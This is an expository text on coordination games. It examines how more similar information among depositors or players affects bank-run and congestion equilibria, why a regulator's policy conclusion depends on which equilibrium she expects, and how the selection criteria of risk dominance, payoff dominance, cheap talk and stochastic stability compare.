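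Greater similarity also matters when depositors keep playing the same equilibrium. If low and middle types run, the expected number of runners is 4/3 under both structures, because each depositor sees each signal as often as before. But the chance that both run rises from 0.444 under G to 0.533 under F, and the chance that neither runs rises from 0.111 to 0.2. If the bank fails only when both run, it fails more often under F.

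The restriction to symmetric pure strategies matters little for the extreme equilibria. The procedures of dropping out and joining in treat identical depositors identically, so in these games they end in symmetric equilibria where no one randomises. For two players, Basak and colleagues also prove a version that does not assume equilibrium. If an action survives the repeated elimination of choices that are always worse than another, it still survives when information becomes more CAD-similar. They extend the main theorem to games in which some players' actions count for more than others' and the players' signals follow different distributions.

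### Near matches and cutoff strategies

CAD requires exact matches to become more likely, which may be too strict when signals are ordered. Suppose two depositors each see a rating of a bank from 1 to 4, independently and with equal chances. The joint distribution then changes. For a depositor who sees a 2, the chance that the other has a 3 rises from 25% to 37.5%, and the chance that the other has a 4 falls from 25% to 12.5%. Her chance of an exact match has not changed, but the other's rating is now likely to be closer to hers. Similarly, for a depositor who sees a 3, the chance that the other has a 2 rises to 37.5% and the chance of a 1 falls to 12.5%. To keep each rating equally common, depositors who see a 1 or a 4 must then become more likely to have the same rating as the other. This change does not satisfy CAD, because a depositor who sees a 2 is now more likely to be paired with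 one who sees a 3.

Basak and colleagues therefore define a weaker order, contour-set CAD. It requires only that, for every unbroken range of signals that includes a player's own, she thinks another player's signal is at least as likely to lie in that range under the higher structure as under the lower one. The change in bank ratings satisfies this requirement. Every structure that is higher under CAD is also higher under contour-set CAD, but not the other way round.

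The weaker order is enough for cutoff strategies, because a depositor who runs on every signal below a cutoff divides the signals into two unbroken ranges. The second theorem applies this order to games in which everyone's payoff depends on a shared unknown state, such as the bank's strength θ. If each player's own signal stays as informative as before, and the signals become more similar in the contour-set order in every state where their joint distribution changes, then every cutoff equilibrium remains an equilibrium. Under Van Zandt and Vives's conditions, the largest and smallest equilibria are in cutoff strategies, so the result applies to them.

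The theorem's condition applies to each state separately because other people's actions may matter more in some states than in others. In the original two-depositor game, a run by one depositor lowers the payoff of the one who stays by 1, whatever θ is. For games like this, Basak and colleagues show that it is enough for similarity to rise on average across the states.

The converse of this theorem also requires that no signal's implied beliefs about the state be a weighted sum of the beliefs implied by the other signals, with weights that add up to 1. If payoffs depended on each player's own signal, the proof could adjust each type's payoff separately. With a shared state, it can adjust payoffs only state by state, so the signals must imply sufficiently different beliefs about the state. This condition is very restrictive because it allows at most as many signals as there are states. If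 a bank can only be sound or unsound, for example, the converse covers at most two signals. The result that cutoff equilibria survive does not need this condition.

### Hard thresholds with many players

With two players, payoffs are always linear in the number of others acting, because that number is either 0 or 1. With more players, linearity has to be assumed. It holds in Morris and Shin's version of the bank game, where the payoff from staying rises at a constant rate with the share of others who stay, but not in a currency attack that succeeds only if a fixed number of speculators join. CAD controls how many others a player expects to share her signal on average, but with such a threshold, she cares about the probability that enough of them do.

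Two three-person distributions from Basak and colleagues' appendix illustrate the problem. Suppose three speculators each see a signal that a currency is weak or strong. An attack costs 0.4 and pays 1 if all three attack, and speculators who see the strong signal never attack. Under the old structure, all three see the weak signal with probability 1/4, and otherwise exactly one does. Under the new structure, all three see it with probability 1/6, exactly two do with probability 1/2, and nobody does with probability 1/3. Each speculator sees the weak signal with probability 1/2 under both structures.

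Given a speculator's own signal, the chance that any particular other speculator has the same one rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the new structure is CAD-higher. A speculator with the weak signal now always has at least one other who shares it, but she needs both others, and the chance that both share it falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An attack by everyone who sees the weak signal is an equilibrium under the old structure, because its expected payoff of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.4, but nobody attacks under the new structure.

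The strong CAD order rules out such cases. It requires that, for any group of signals that includes a player's own and any number k, the chance that at least k others have signals in the group does not fall. The third theorem states that one structure is higher than another in this order exactly when it preserves every symmetric pure equilibrium in every coordination game of this kind, whether or not payoffs are linear. As in the main theorem, payoffs depend on each player's own signal.

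Sharing posts can make information more similar in the strong order. Suppose that with some probability everyone sees the same post, and otherwise each person sees a separately drawn one. For any set of signals that includes a person's own, raising that probability makes it more likely that at least a given number of others, whatever that number is, also have signals in the set. Anyone applying this to an attack or a run with a sharp tipping point should check that the strong order holds.

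### Similar signals and public signals

More similar information differs from more public information. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) describes how a public signal both tells people about the facts and gives them a focal point for their beliefs about one another. In the paper's model, people try to choose numbers close to both an unknown value and other people's numbers. Each person sees a public signal and a private one. If the two signals are equally precise, the best estimate of the unknown value gives them equal weight. But if people care equally about matching the value and matching each other, they give the public signal a weight of 2/3, because it also helps them predict others' choices. Any error in the public signal therefore has an outsized effect on what people choose.

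A rise in CAD similarity changes only what people believe about each other, whereas adding a public signal also changes what they believe about the facts. If the probability that both depositors see the same post rises from 0.4 to 1, each post in effect becomes public, but a depositor learns no more about the bank from it than before. In this extreme case, a public signal replaces the private ones. The theory of global games usually studies public signals that are added to private ones, so its results on public information do not carry over directly.

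Greater similarity brings people closer to common knowledge, as measured by common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Suppose the fact is that a bank is sound. When signals become CAD-higher, the types who give it a probability of at least p stay the same, since nobody has learned anything new about the bank. But each of them now thinks it more likely that the others are among those types. The same argument applies at every further step, so the fact is common p-belief for at least as many types as before.

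*Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs* (Awaya and Krishna, 2025) seems to find the opposite. In its example, two people can each invest at a cost c, and an investment pays 1 only if conditions are good and the other person also invests. Before deciding, each person receives two pieces of news. If conditions are good, each piece is good with probability 4/5. If conditions are bad, all the news is bad, so one piece of good news proves that conditions are good.

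A person who has had one piece of good news and one of bad has to guess whether the other has had any good news. If their news is independent, the chance is 0.96. Awaya and Krishna then make each piece of news more similar across the two people, without changing how informative it is. A person who gets good news now gives a 0.9 chance, instead of 0.8, that the other did too, and a person who gets bad news in good conditions gives a 0.6 chance, instead of 0.2, that the other also got bad news. The chance that the other has had no good news rises from 0.04 to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the chance that the other has had some falls to 0.94. If investing costs 0.95, a person with mixed news no longer invests. A person with two pieces of good news doesn't invest either, since she gives only a 0.81 chance that the other has also had two, so the equilibrium with investment disappears.

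Basak and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a person's signal is everything she has seen. Each piece of news has become more similar in the CAD sense, but the two pieces taken together have not. A person with good news followed by bad is more likely than before to meet someone with the same history (0.54 instead of 0.16), but she is also more likely to meet someone who has had only bad news, an increase that CAD doesn't allow. Awaya and Krishna show that the same problem arises with any large enough number of pieces of news. There are then values of p for which good conditions can be common p-belief when the news is less correlated but not when it is more correlated.

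Depositors who scroll through dozens of posts are in a similar position. To apply the CAD theorems, an analyst has to compare everything these depositors have read, because knowing that a given post has become more widely shared is not enough.

### When people want to do the opposite of others

In a congestion game, an action becomes less attractive as more people take it, as when firms consider entering a market with room for only a few. Greater similarity of information then has the opposite effect from the one it has in coordination games. When payoffs are linear in the number of others acting, Basak and colleagues prove that one information structure is CAD-higher than another exactly when its set of symmetric pure equilibria is contained in the other's in every congestion game. The same result holds for the strong order without linear payoffs.

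Suppose two firms receive the same three signals as the depositors. Low types never enter the market and high types always do. A middle type gets 0.7 if it enters alone and −0.3 if the other firm enters too, so it enters if it thinks the chance that the other firm enters is at most 0.7. If all middle types plan to enter, that chance is 0.667 under G, so entering is an equilibrium. Under F it is 0.8, so a middle type would rather stay out. But if all middle types stay out under F, the chance falls to 0.2 and a middle type would rather enter. The game therefore has no symmetric pure equilibrium under F, though it can still have equilibria in which the firms randomise or follow different rules.

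Many group efforts combine the two kinds of game, because people want the effort to succeed but would rather others did the work. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024), in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, give an example in which two people can each work on a project that may be worth completing. If both work, they are certain to complete it, and if only one works, the probability of completion is q. Someone who knows the project is worthwhile can therefore, by working, raise the probability of success by 1 − q if the other person works and by q if not.

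Let P be the chance that the other person also knows the project is worthwhile and so works. The expected benefit of working is (1 − q)P + q(1 − P). Suppose working costs 0.5 and greater similarity raises P from 0.4 to 0.6. If q is 0.2, the benefit rises from 0.44 to 0.56, and both people become willing to work when they know the project is worthwhile. If q is 0.8, the benefit falls from 0.56 to 0.44, and working stops being an equilibrium because each would rather leave the job to the other. Basak and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of protests against a regime, where more similar information increases the largest equilibrium turnout when success needs many participants but can reduce it when a few are enough.

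## Why the regulator's conclusion reverses with the expected equilibrium

Suppose a bank regulator could make depositors' information less alike, for example by getting social media platforms to vary what they show to similar users. Basak and colleagues argue that she should want less similar information if she expects the equilibrium with the largest run, but more similar information if she expects the one with the smallest run. Two regulators who expect different equilibria can therefore agree about the bank, the depositors' payoffs and the effect of the policy on what people know, and still recommend opposite policies.

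### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. The regulator wants the expected number of runners to be as low as possible.
2. The policy changes only the similarity of depositors' signals. Each depositor sees each signal as often as before and learns as much from it about the bank.
3. When signals become more similar, the expected number of runners rises or stays the same in the largest-run equilibrium, and falls or stays the same in the smallest-run equilibrium.
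4. The regulator expects the same extreme equilibrium before and after the policy.

A regulator who always expects the largest run (the pessimist) therefore never gains from greater similarity, and one who always expects the smallest run (the optimist) never loses from it. The third premise is the theorem on CAD similarity from the previous section. The other three are assumptions about the regulator, the policy and the depositors, and each can fail.

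### Three banks

The information structures G and F from the previous section show how the reversal works. Under G the two depositors' signals are independent, and under F the depositors see the same post with probability 0.4. Low types always run and high types always stay. A middle type's payoff from staying is

x + (chance that the other depositor stays) − 1,

and she runs if this is negative. If only low types run, the expected number of runners is 2/3. If middle types run too, it is 4/3.

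If a middle type at a fairly strong bank (x = 0.7) expects other middle types to run, she expects the other depositor to stay only with a high signal. Under G, her payoff from staying is 0.7 + 0.333 − 1 = 0.033, so she stays and the larger run is not an equilibrium. Under F, it is 0.7 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.1, so she runs and the larger run is an equilibrium. If she expects other middle types to stay, her payoff from staying is 0.367 under G and 0.5 under F, so the smaller run is an equilibrium under both. The pessimist therefore concludes that moving from G to F doubles the expected number of runners, while the optimist sees no change.

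At a weaker bank, with x = 0.3, the smaller run is an equilibrium only under F. If a middle type expects other middle types to stay, her payoff from staying is 0.3 + 0.667 − 1 = −0.033 under G, so she runs, but 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1 under F, so she stays. If she expects them to run, her payoff from staying is −0.367 under G and −0.5 under F, so the larger run is an equilibrium under both. The optimist therefore concludes that greater similarity halves the expected number of runners, and the pessimist sees no change.

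At x = 0.5, both runs are equilibria under both structures. A middle type who expects other middle types to run gets −0.167 from staying under G and −0.3 under F. If she expects them to stay, she gets 0.167 from staying under G and 0.3 under F. Greater similarity strengthens her incentive to do what other middle types do, but that incentive is already strong enough under G to sustain either equilibrium.

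| Bank | Expected runners under G | Expected runners under F | Pessimist prefers | Optimist prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.7 | 2/3 | 2/3 or 4/3 | G | Neither |
| x = 0.5 | 2/3 or 4/3 | 2/3 or 4/3 | Neither | Neither |
| x = 0.3 | 4/3 | 2/3 or 4/3 | Neither | F |

The effect comes in jumps. At x = 0.7, the larger run is an equilibrium when the chance of seeing the same post is at least 0.1. A pessimist who cut that chance from 0.4 to 0.2 would therefore achieve nothing by her own measure, but cutting it to 0.05 would eliminate that equilibrium.

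### Disagreement about a single bank

At each of these three banks, at most one of the two regulators cares about similarity, so they never have opposite strict preferences. This must happen when only one type is undecided, because at least one of the two runs is then already an equilibrium under G, and greater similarity can add only the other. Basak and colleagues therefore start each half of their argument from a different information structure.

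With two undecided types, the regulators can disagree about the same bank. Suppose there are four equally likely signals: low, fairly low, fairly high and high. Low types always run and high types always stay. The value of x is 0.2 for fairly low types and 0.8 for fairly high types.

If the signals are independent, a fairly high type stays even if she expects only high types to stay, because 0.8 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.05. A fairly low type runs even if she expects only low types to run, because 0.2 + 0.75 − 1 = −0.05. There is therefore only one equilibrium, and the expected number of runners in it is one.

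If the depositors now see the same post with probability 0.4, each thinks the other has the same signal as she does with probability 0.55 and each of the other signals with probability 0.15. If a fairly high type expects only high types to stay, her payoff from staying is now 0.8 + 0.15 − 1 = −0.05, so she runs. If a fairly low type expects only low types to run, her payoff from staying is 0.2 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.05, so she stays. The old equilibrium survives, and there are two new ones, with 1.5 and 0.5 expected runners. The pessimist therefore expects greater similarity to add half a runner on average, while the optimist expects it to remove half a runner.

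A third regulator might expect depositors to carry on as before when their information becomes more similar, because their old behaviour is still an equilibrium. She can't assume this when information becomes less similar, because that change can destroy the equilibrium they are playing. A move from F to G would end a larger run already under way at x = 0.7, but would start one among calm depositors at x = 0.3. A regulator who relies on current behaviour therefore has to know how strong the bank is before she reduces similarity.

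### What the regulator counts

Basak and colleagues first describe the policymaker as wanting to minimise the probability of a run, but their argument uses the expected number of runners. These two aims can lead to different policies.

Suppose the bank fails only if both depositors run. At x = 0.7, only the low types run in G's unique equilibrium, and the bank fails with probability 0.111. Only the low types run in F's best equilibrium too, but there the bank fails with probability 0.2. The optimist was indifferent when she judged by the number of runners, but now she prefers less similarity, as the pessimist does.

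Moving from G to F makes the depositors' choices match more often, although neither depositor changes strategy. In both equilibria, the chance that both run and the chance that neither runs each rise by 0.089, and the chance that exactly one runs falls by 0.178.

Let L(k) be the harm the regulator attaches to k depositors running. With strategies fixed, moving from G to F changes the expected harm by

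0.089 × [L(0) + L(2) − 2L(1)].

If she counts runners, L(k) = k and the bracket is 0. If the bank fails only when both depositors run, the bracket is 1, so similarity is harmful. If a single withdrawal makes the bank fail, the bracket is −1 and similarity helps, because the depositors' withdrawals coincide more often, so there are more occasions when nobody runs.

The next table gives the probability of failure under each assumption. Where there are two equilibria, the better one comes first.

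| Bank | Both must run: G | Both must run: F | One is enough: G | One is enough: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.7 | 0.111 | 0.200 or 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.467 or 0.800 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.111 or 0.444 | 0.200 or 0.533 | 0.556 or 0.889 | 0.467 or 0.800 |
| x = 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.200 or 0.533 | 0.889 | 0.467 or 0.800 |

When both must run, the pessimistic and optimistic regulators both prefer G at x = 0.7 and x = 0.5, and disagree only at x = 0.3. When one runner is enough, they both prefer F at x = 0.5 and x = 0.3, and disagree only at x = 0.7. So the reversal still occurs, but for different banks, and at x = 0.5 the regulators now agree on a strict preference where before neither had one.

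A regulator might instead care about the depositors' own payoffs. A depositor who stays while the other runs loses 1, so depositors gain when mismatches become rarer. At x = 0.7, moving to F raises their combined expected payoff by 0.178 if they keep to the smaller run, but lowers it by 0.289 if they switch to the larger one. The optimist would favour similarity at this bank, although similarity makes a run by both depositors more likely.

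The same issue arises in protests. Basak and colleagues note that more similar information makes it more likely both that everyone turns out and that nobody does, so its effect on the chance of success is unclear in general. In their model of two groups whose sizes follow Poisson distributions with the same average, greater similarity cannot lower the highest equilibrium probability of success if success needs more than about 1.44 times the average group size. Above that level, a protest by both groups is more than twice as likely to succeed as a protest by one, so the gain from their turning out together outweighs the loss from their staying home together. In a supplement, they find that more similar information in the state where regime change is harmful has the opposite effects from those in their main analysis.

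With three or more players, even the claim about everyone acting together can fail. In the currency example from the previous section, the three speculators are less likely to all see the weak signal together under the more similar structure. If they attacked whenever they saw that signal, a central bank that could withstand two attackers but not three would be safer. A bank that could not withstand two would be in more danger, because the chance of at least two attackers rises from 1/4 to 2/3.

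How much selection matters can also depend on what an analyst wants to predict. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) simulates an entry subsidy in a market with room for at most two firms. The firms compete rather than coordinate, but this game too can have several equilibria. In roughly nine cases out of ten, the stable equilibria agree on how the subsidy changes the share of time that both firms are active. They differ sharply on which firm serves the market, because they tend to come in pairs with the firms' roles swapped.

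### Policies that do more than change similarity

The second premise is hard for a real policy to meet. A platform that varied its feeds would probably change what each depositor learns about the bank as well as what she can infer about other depositors. Suppose the more varied posts included more rumours, so that each depositor saw the low signal 40% of the time instead of a third of the time. If only depositors who saw the low signal ran, the expected number of runners would rise from 0.667 to 0.8, however similar the signals were.

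The fourth premise, that depositors keep to the same extreme, is harder to defend. Ennis and Keister (2001), in *Optimal Policy with Probabilistic Equilibrium Selection*, point out that whenever there are several equilibria, a government's actions may affect which one people play. They discuss a sales tax on internet shopping, then a new and uncertain market. Shopping online became more worthwhile as more people did it, so a large market and a small one could both be equilibria. If people expected a large market only when online purchases were tax-free, that expectation would be self-fulfilling, and even a tax that mattered little to each buyer could shrink the market.

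A tax exemption of this kind makes one equilibrium focal, meaning that it stands out and people expect each other to choose it. Changing depositors' information could do the same. Suppose that at x = 0.5 depositors are calm, and the regulator announces that their news feeds have become dangerously alike and that she will diversify them. If each depositor takes this as a sign that the others are about to run, the expected number of runners doubles from 2/3 to 4/3, even though the policy moves them from F to G. Under the original argument, the policy would have no effect on this bank. An announcement that depositors found reassuring could have the opposite effect.

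One response is to give each equilibrium a probability and let that probability depend on the policy. Ennis and Keister consider a government choosing a policy τ when there is a good equilibrium worth g(τ) and a bad one worth b(τ). If people reach the good one with probability π(τ), the government should maximise

π(τ)g(τ) + (1 − π(τ))b(τ).

At an interior optimum,

πg′ + (1 − π)b′ + π′(g − b) = 0,

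where a prime marks the effect of a small change in policy. The first two terms are the policy's effects on the value of each equilibrium. The third is its effect on selection, and an analyst who holds selection fixed leaves it out.

At x = 0.5, a regulator who counts runners needs to consider only the third term, because similarity does not change the number of runners in either equilibrium. If depositors play the smaller run with probability π, the expected number of runners is 4/3 − (2/3)π. If moving from G to F raised π from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected number would fall from 1 to 0.8, but if the move lowered π to 0.2, the expected number would rise to 1.2.

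Ennis and Keister find that the policy that maximizes the value of the good equilibrium is generally not the best one, because a small change from it barely lowers that value but can noticeably raise the chance of reaching the good equilibrium. They derive the probabilities from a process in which people repeatedly choose, observe what happened and revise their beliefs. An action that is less risky when others' behaviour is uncertain is more likely to prevail. In *Aggregate Demand Management with Multiple Equilibria* (2003), they apply a related idea to a government that taxes trade to pay for a public good. When selection depends on risk dominance, higher taxes make the better outcome less likely.

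It isn't obvious that these probabilities carry over to bank runs, since depositors rarely get to practise and a run can be over in a day. Ennis and Keister use their learning process to estimate how likely the economy is to end up in each equilibrium, not to describe short-run behaviour accurately. But their objection to holding selection fixed does not depend on the learning process. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) takes a more agnostic approach, with separate selection rules for the game before a policy and the game after it. Each rule is a probability distribution over equilibria.

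Standard policy advice can be overturned when the policy itself affects which equilibrium is selected. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) considers a planner who subsidises two people to take part in a joint activity. If the planner ignores selection, each person may believe that the other will stay out, so the planner has to pay one of them enough to take part regardless. The paper then adds uncertainty, as in global games, which leaves a single equilibrium for any pair of subsidies. A subsidy to one person now also gives the other a reason to expect that person to take part, so the standard result no longer holds.

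### Equilibria outside the theorem

The theorem covers only symmetric equilibria without randomising, but this restriction does not matter for the pessimist or the optimist, because the largest and smallest equilibria are of that kind. Basak and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their protest model, which allows the two groups to follow different rules. When coordination is the main obstacle, the equilibrium with the highest turnout is symmetric and involves no randomising.

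The two-depositor game has no equilibrium in which one depositor's middle type runs and the other's stays. The depositor whose middle type stays would face a partner who runs more often than she does, while the other depositor would face a partner who runs less often. If running were worthwhile for the middle type who runs, it would therefore be even more worthwhile for the one who stays.

There is also an equilibrium in which middle types randomise, and it can differ between G and F even when the extreme equilibria do not. At x = 0.6, both runs are equilibria under both structures. In the randomised equilibrium, middle types stay with probability 0.2 under G and 0.333 under F, so the expected number of runners falls from 1.2 under G to 1.11 under F. At x = 0.4, it rises from 0.8 to 0.89. A regulator who expected this equilibrium would therefore support similarity at the stronger bank and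 oppose it at the weaker one, whereas the optimist and the pessimist would see no reason to intervene at either. But this equilibrium is unstable, so it gives the regulator little reason to act.

### Without a selection rule

A regulator who counts expected runners, but has no view about which equilibrium depositors will play, can still draw conclusions about some banks. At x = 0.7, moving from G to F cannot reduce the number of runners, because under G that number is already at its minimum. At x = 0.3, the move cannot increase the number. At x = 0.5, the change could be anywhere from a fall of 2/3 to a rise of 2/3, depending on which equilibrium depositors play before and after the move.

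A rule about information on social media would apply to many banks at once, and the regulator might not know how strong each one is. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under G, the average number of expected runners per bank is 0.89 if depositors always play the smallest-run equilibrium and 1.11 if they always play the largest. Under F, the averages are 0.8 and 1.2. Greater similarity widens the range at both ends, so the average could rise or fall. Suppose also that depositors play the smallest-run equilibrium with the same probability wherever both exist, and that the policy doesn't change this probability. Similarity then reduces runs if the probability is above one half and increases them if it is below.

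## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

To estimate how likely each equilibrium is, a regulator needs a theory of how depositors come to play one rather than another. The best-known attempt is *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), in which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to select a single equilibrium for every game from its payoffs alone. They used two criteria that can conflict. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, and risk dominance selects the one that is safer for players who are unsure what the others will do.

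### The two criteria in the bank game

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player gets more in it than in any other equilibrium. When θ is between 0 and 1, each depositor gets θ if both stay and 0 if both run, so both staying is payoff dominant. The criterion predicts that both will stay even at θ = 0.01, when a depositor who stays gains only 0.01 if the other stays and loses 0.99 if the other runs.

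Risk dominance takes these losses into account. For games with two players and two actions, Harsanyi and Selten worked out how much each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and multiplied the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. A depositor who leaves the calm equilibrium gets 0 instead of θ, so she loses θ. One who leaves the run gets θ − 1 instead of 0, so she loses 1 − θ. Staying is therefore risk dominant when

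θ × θ > (1 − θ) × (1 − θ),

that is, when θ is above 1/2. Below 1/2, running is risk dominant even though both depositors would prefer to stay together.

When the players are identical, this test picks the action each would choose if she thought the other equally likely to stay or run. When they differ, the product weighs one player's risk against the other's. If θ is 0.8 for one depositor and 0.3 for the other, the products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for staying and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for running. Staying is therefore risk dominant, even though the second depositor would run if she thought the first equally likely to stay or run.

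The products are equal at θ = 1/2, the middle state in the example that Basak and colleagues use to introduce information similarity. Neither action is safer there, so risk dominance makes no prediction, but payoff dominance still predicts that both depositors stay.

Harsanyi and Selten's general definition replaces the fifty-fifty belief, which may look arbitrary, with a belief about the other depositor's belief. Each depositor supposes that the other has assigned some probability z to the calm equilibrium and will stay if z is at least 1 − θ. Not knowing z, she treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so she gives a probability of θ to the other staying. She stays if this probability is at least 1 − θ, which means θ must be at least 1/2, the same cutoff as before.

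Harsanyi and Selten also derived the product test from a short list of requirements. The most important is that the selected equilibrium should depend only on the players' best replies. Payoff dominance fails this requirement. Suppose the government paid each depositor 1 in compensation whenever the other ran, whatever she did. Neither depositor's best reply would change, so the same equilibrium would be risk dominant. But each would now get 1 if both ran, which is more than θ, so running would become payoff dominant.

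A regulator who expects risk-dominant play would see no benefit in raising a bank's strength from 0.6 to 0.8, but would expect a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 to stop a run. She would also be indifferent to information similarity in the three-signal example, at least if she measured outcomes by the number of runners. If a middle type at x = 0.7 thinks other middle types are equally likely to stay or run, her average payoff from staying is (0.367 + 0.033)/2 = 0.2 when signals are independent, and (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2 when depositors see the same post with probability 0.4. The average is always x − 1/2 because good and bad news are symmetric. Similarity makes the depositor more confident in whichever equilibrium she expects, without making either equilibrium safer than the other.

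### Talking players into the better outcome

The case for payoff dominance is that rational players can all see which equilibrium is better for everyone, so they should be able to reach it. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten accepted this argument and gave payoff dominance priority whenever the two criteria conflicted. But knowing that both depositors would gain if both stayed does not by itself give either one a reason to expect the other to stay.

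If the players could talk first, they might agree on which equilibrium to play. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that small groups facing a coordination problem usually can and will talk. They apply two tests to a message about what the speaker plans to do. The message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once she expected the listener to believe it. It is self-signaling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend the speaker wants to eat with, passes both tests.

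The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises to cooperate can fail the second. Farrell and Rabin retell his example as a hunt in which Artemis and Calliope each choose between stag, which takes two people to hunt, and rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

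Hunting stag is payoff dominant. But a hunter who alone deviates from the stag equilibrium loses 1, while one who alone deviates from the rabbit equilibrium loses 7. Hunting rabbits is therefore risk dominant, because the product of the two hunters' losses is 49 for the rabbit equilibrium and 1 for the stag equilibrium. A hunter should hunt stag only if she thinks the probability that the other will is at least 7/8.

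Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If she means it, she wants Calliope to believe her. She wants the same if she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, because she then gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and only 7 when they compete for rabbits. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the promise, since Artemis would make it either way.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports Joseph Farrell's 1988 suggestion that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker chooses her move before her message, but less clearly so if she chooses it afterwards. If Artemis has not yet decided and expects Calliope to believe her, she does best to hunt stag, so her promise is true and Calliope is right to believe it. But if Artemis expects disbelief, she does best to hunt rabbits, and the disbelief is justified too. Charness accepts that both views are internally consistent, so logic alone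 isn't enough to choose between them. Schlag and Vida (2015) build the distinction into a theory of credible communication, with one model for talk about future plans and another for talk about past actions.

Another reply is that people may dislike lying. Charness points to a model by Hurkens in which sending a message costs something, and the speaker gets her preferred outcome however small that cost is. Charness suggests that even slight discomfort at sending a false message could have the same effect. Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to get the hunters to hunt stag.

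Aumann's objection also depends on the payoffs, because it requires a speaker who plans the safe action to gain when the other takes the risky one. In experiments, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements are fragile in such games. In the two-depositor game, a depositor who runs gets 0 whatever the other does, so she gains nothing by falsely promising to stay. She could gain in Diamond's more detailed model, where the bank can't pay everyone in full and anyone planning to withdraw would like the others to wait. A depositor in that bank who hears others promise to leave their savings there has the same reason to doubt them as Calliope. Thousands of depositors could also hardly all talk to one another.

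Harsanyi and Selten knew of Aumann's argument when they finished their book. They conceded that free communication might not be enough, and that anyone who regards payoff dominance as part of rationality has to assume it from the start. Harsanyi later gave up the assumption, writing in a 1995 paper that Charness quotes that "further reflection on the Aumann (1990) arguments" had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

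### Measuring how much doubt an equilibrium survives

Risk dominance selects the same equilibrium at θ = 0.51 and θ = 0.99, although a depositor at the stronger bank can tolerate far more doubt about what the other depositor will do. Stephen Morris, Rafael Rob and Hyun Song Shin introduced a graded version, p-dominance, in 1995. A pair of actions is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever she thinks the other will play his action in the pair with probability at least p, however she divides the remaining probability among his other actions. An equilibrium is more robust if it is p-dominant for a lower p. Every equilibrium in which nobody randomises is 1-dominant, and a pair of dominant actions is 0-dominant.

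In the bank game, a depositor's critical belief is 1 − θ, so staying is (1 − θ)-dominant and running is θ-dominant. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is 7/8-dominant and hunting rabbits is 1/8-dominant. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is p-dominant for some p below 1/2.

With more than two actions, a game may have no p-dominant equilibrium with p below 1/2. In Schelling's department store, a husband who thinks there is a 0.5 probability that his wife is on the first floor might assign the other 0.5 to the second, and would then be indifferent between the two. Meeting on any of the four floors is therefore p-dominant only for p of at least 1/2, so p-dominance does not help the couple choose a floor.

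### Rare mistakes in a population

The strongest support for risk dominance comes from models in which people reason little about each other. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population whose members play a game repeatedly, move towards whatever is currently doing better, and occasionally make a random change, or "mutation". The population would settle into one equilibrium and stay there forever if there were no mutations. Mutations eventually move it out of any equilibrium, but out of some much sooner than others. Peyton Young analysed a related process in the same year.

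An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mutations become rarer. In symmetric games with two players, two actions and two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one once the population is large enough. The theory of global games selects the same equilibrium in these games, but by a different argument.

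Counting mistakes is the easiest way to see why. Suppose ten depositors have money in a bank with θ = 0.7, and staying pays θ − 1 plus the share of the other nine who stay. Occasionally, a randomly chosen depositor reconsiders. She chooses the best reply to what the others are doing, but with a small probability ε she does the opposite by mistake. The best reply is to stay if at least three of the other nine stay.

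If everyone is running, it takes three mistakes to escape. Once three depositors have stayed by mistake, the next runner to reconsider sees three others staying and joins them. Leaving the calm equilibrium takes seven mistakes, because a depositor who is staying wants to run only when at most two others stay. In the long run, the time the group spends with everyone staying, divided by the time it spends with everyone running, is

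((1 − ε)/ε)⁷⁻³ = ((1 − ε)/ε)⁴.

This ratio is 6,561 if depositors make mistakes 10% of the time and about 96 million if they make mistakes 1% of the time. At θ = 0.3 the counts swap, so the group spends nearly all its time in a run.

### How long is the long run?

These ratios describe what happens eventually, which can take too long to matter. If each of the ten depositors reconsiders once a day on average and makes mistakes 1% of the time, a group that starts with everyone running takes about 12 years on average to switch to everyone staying. With 100 depositors, the switch takes 30 mistakes instead of three, and the average wait exceeds 10³⁰ years, so the larger group remains where it started for any period that a regulator cares about.

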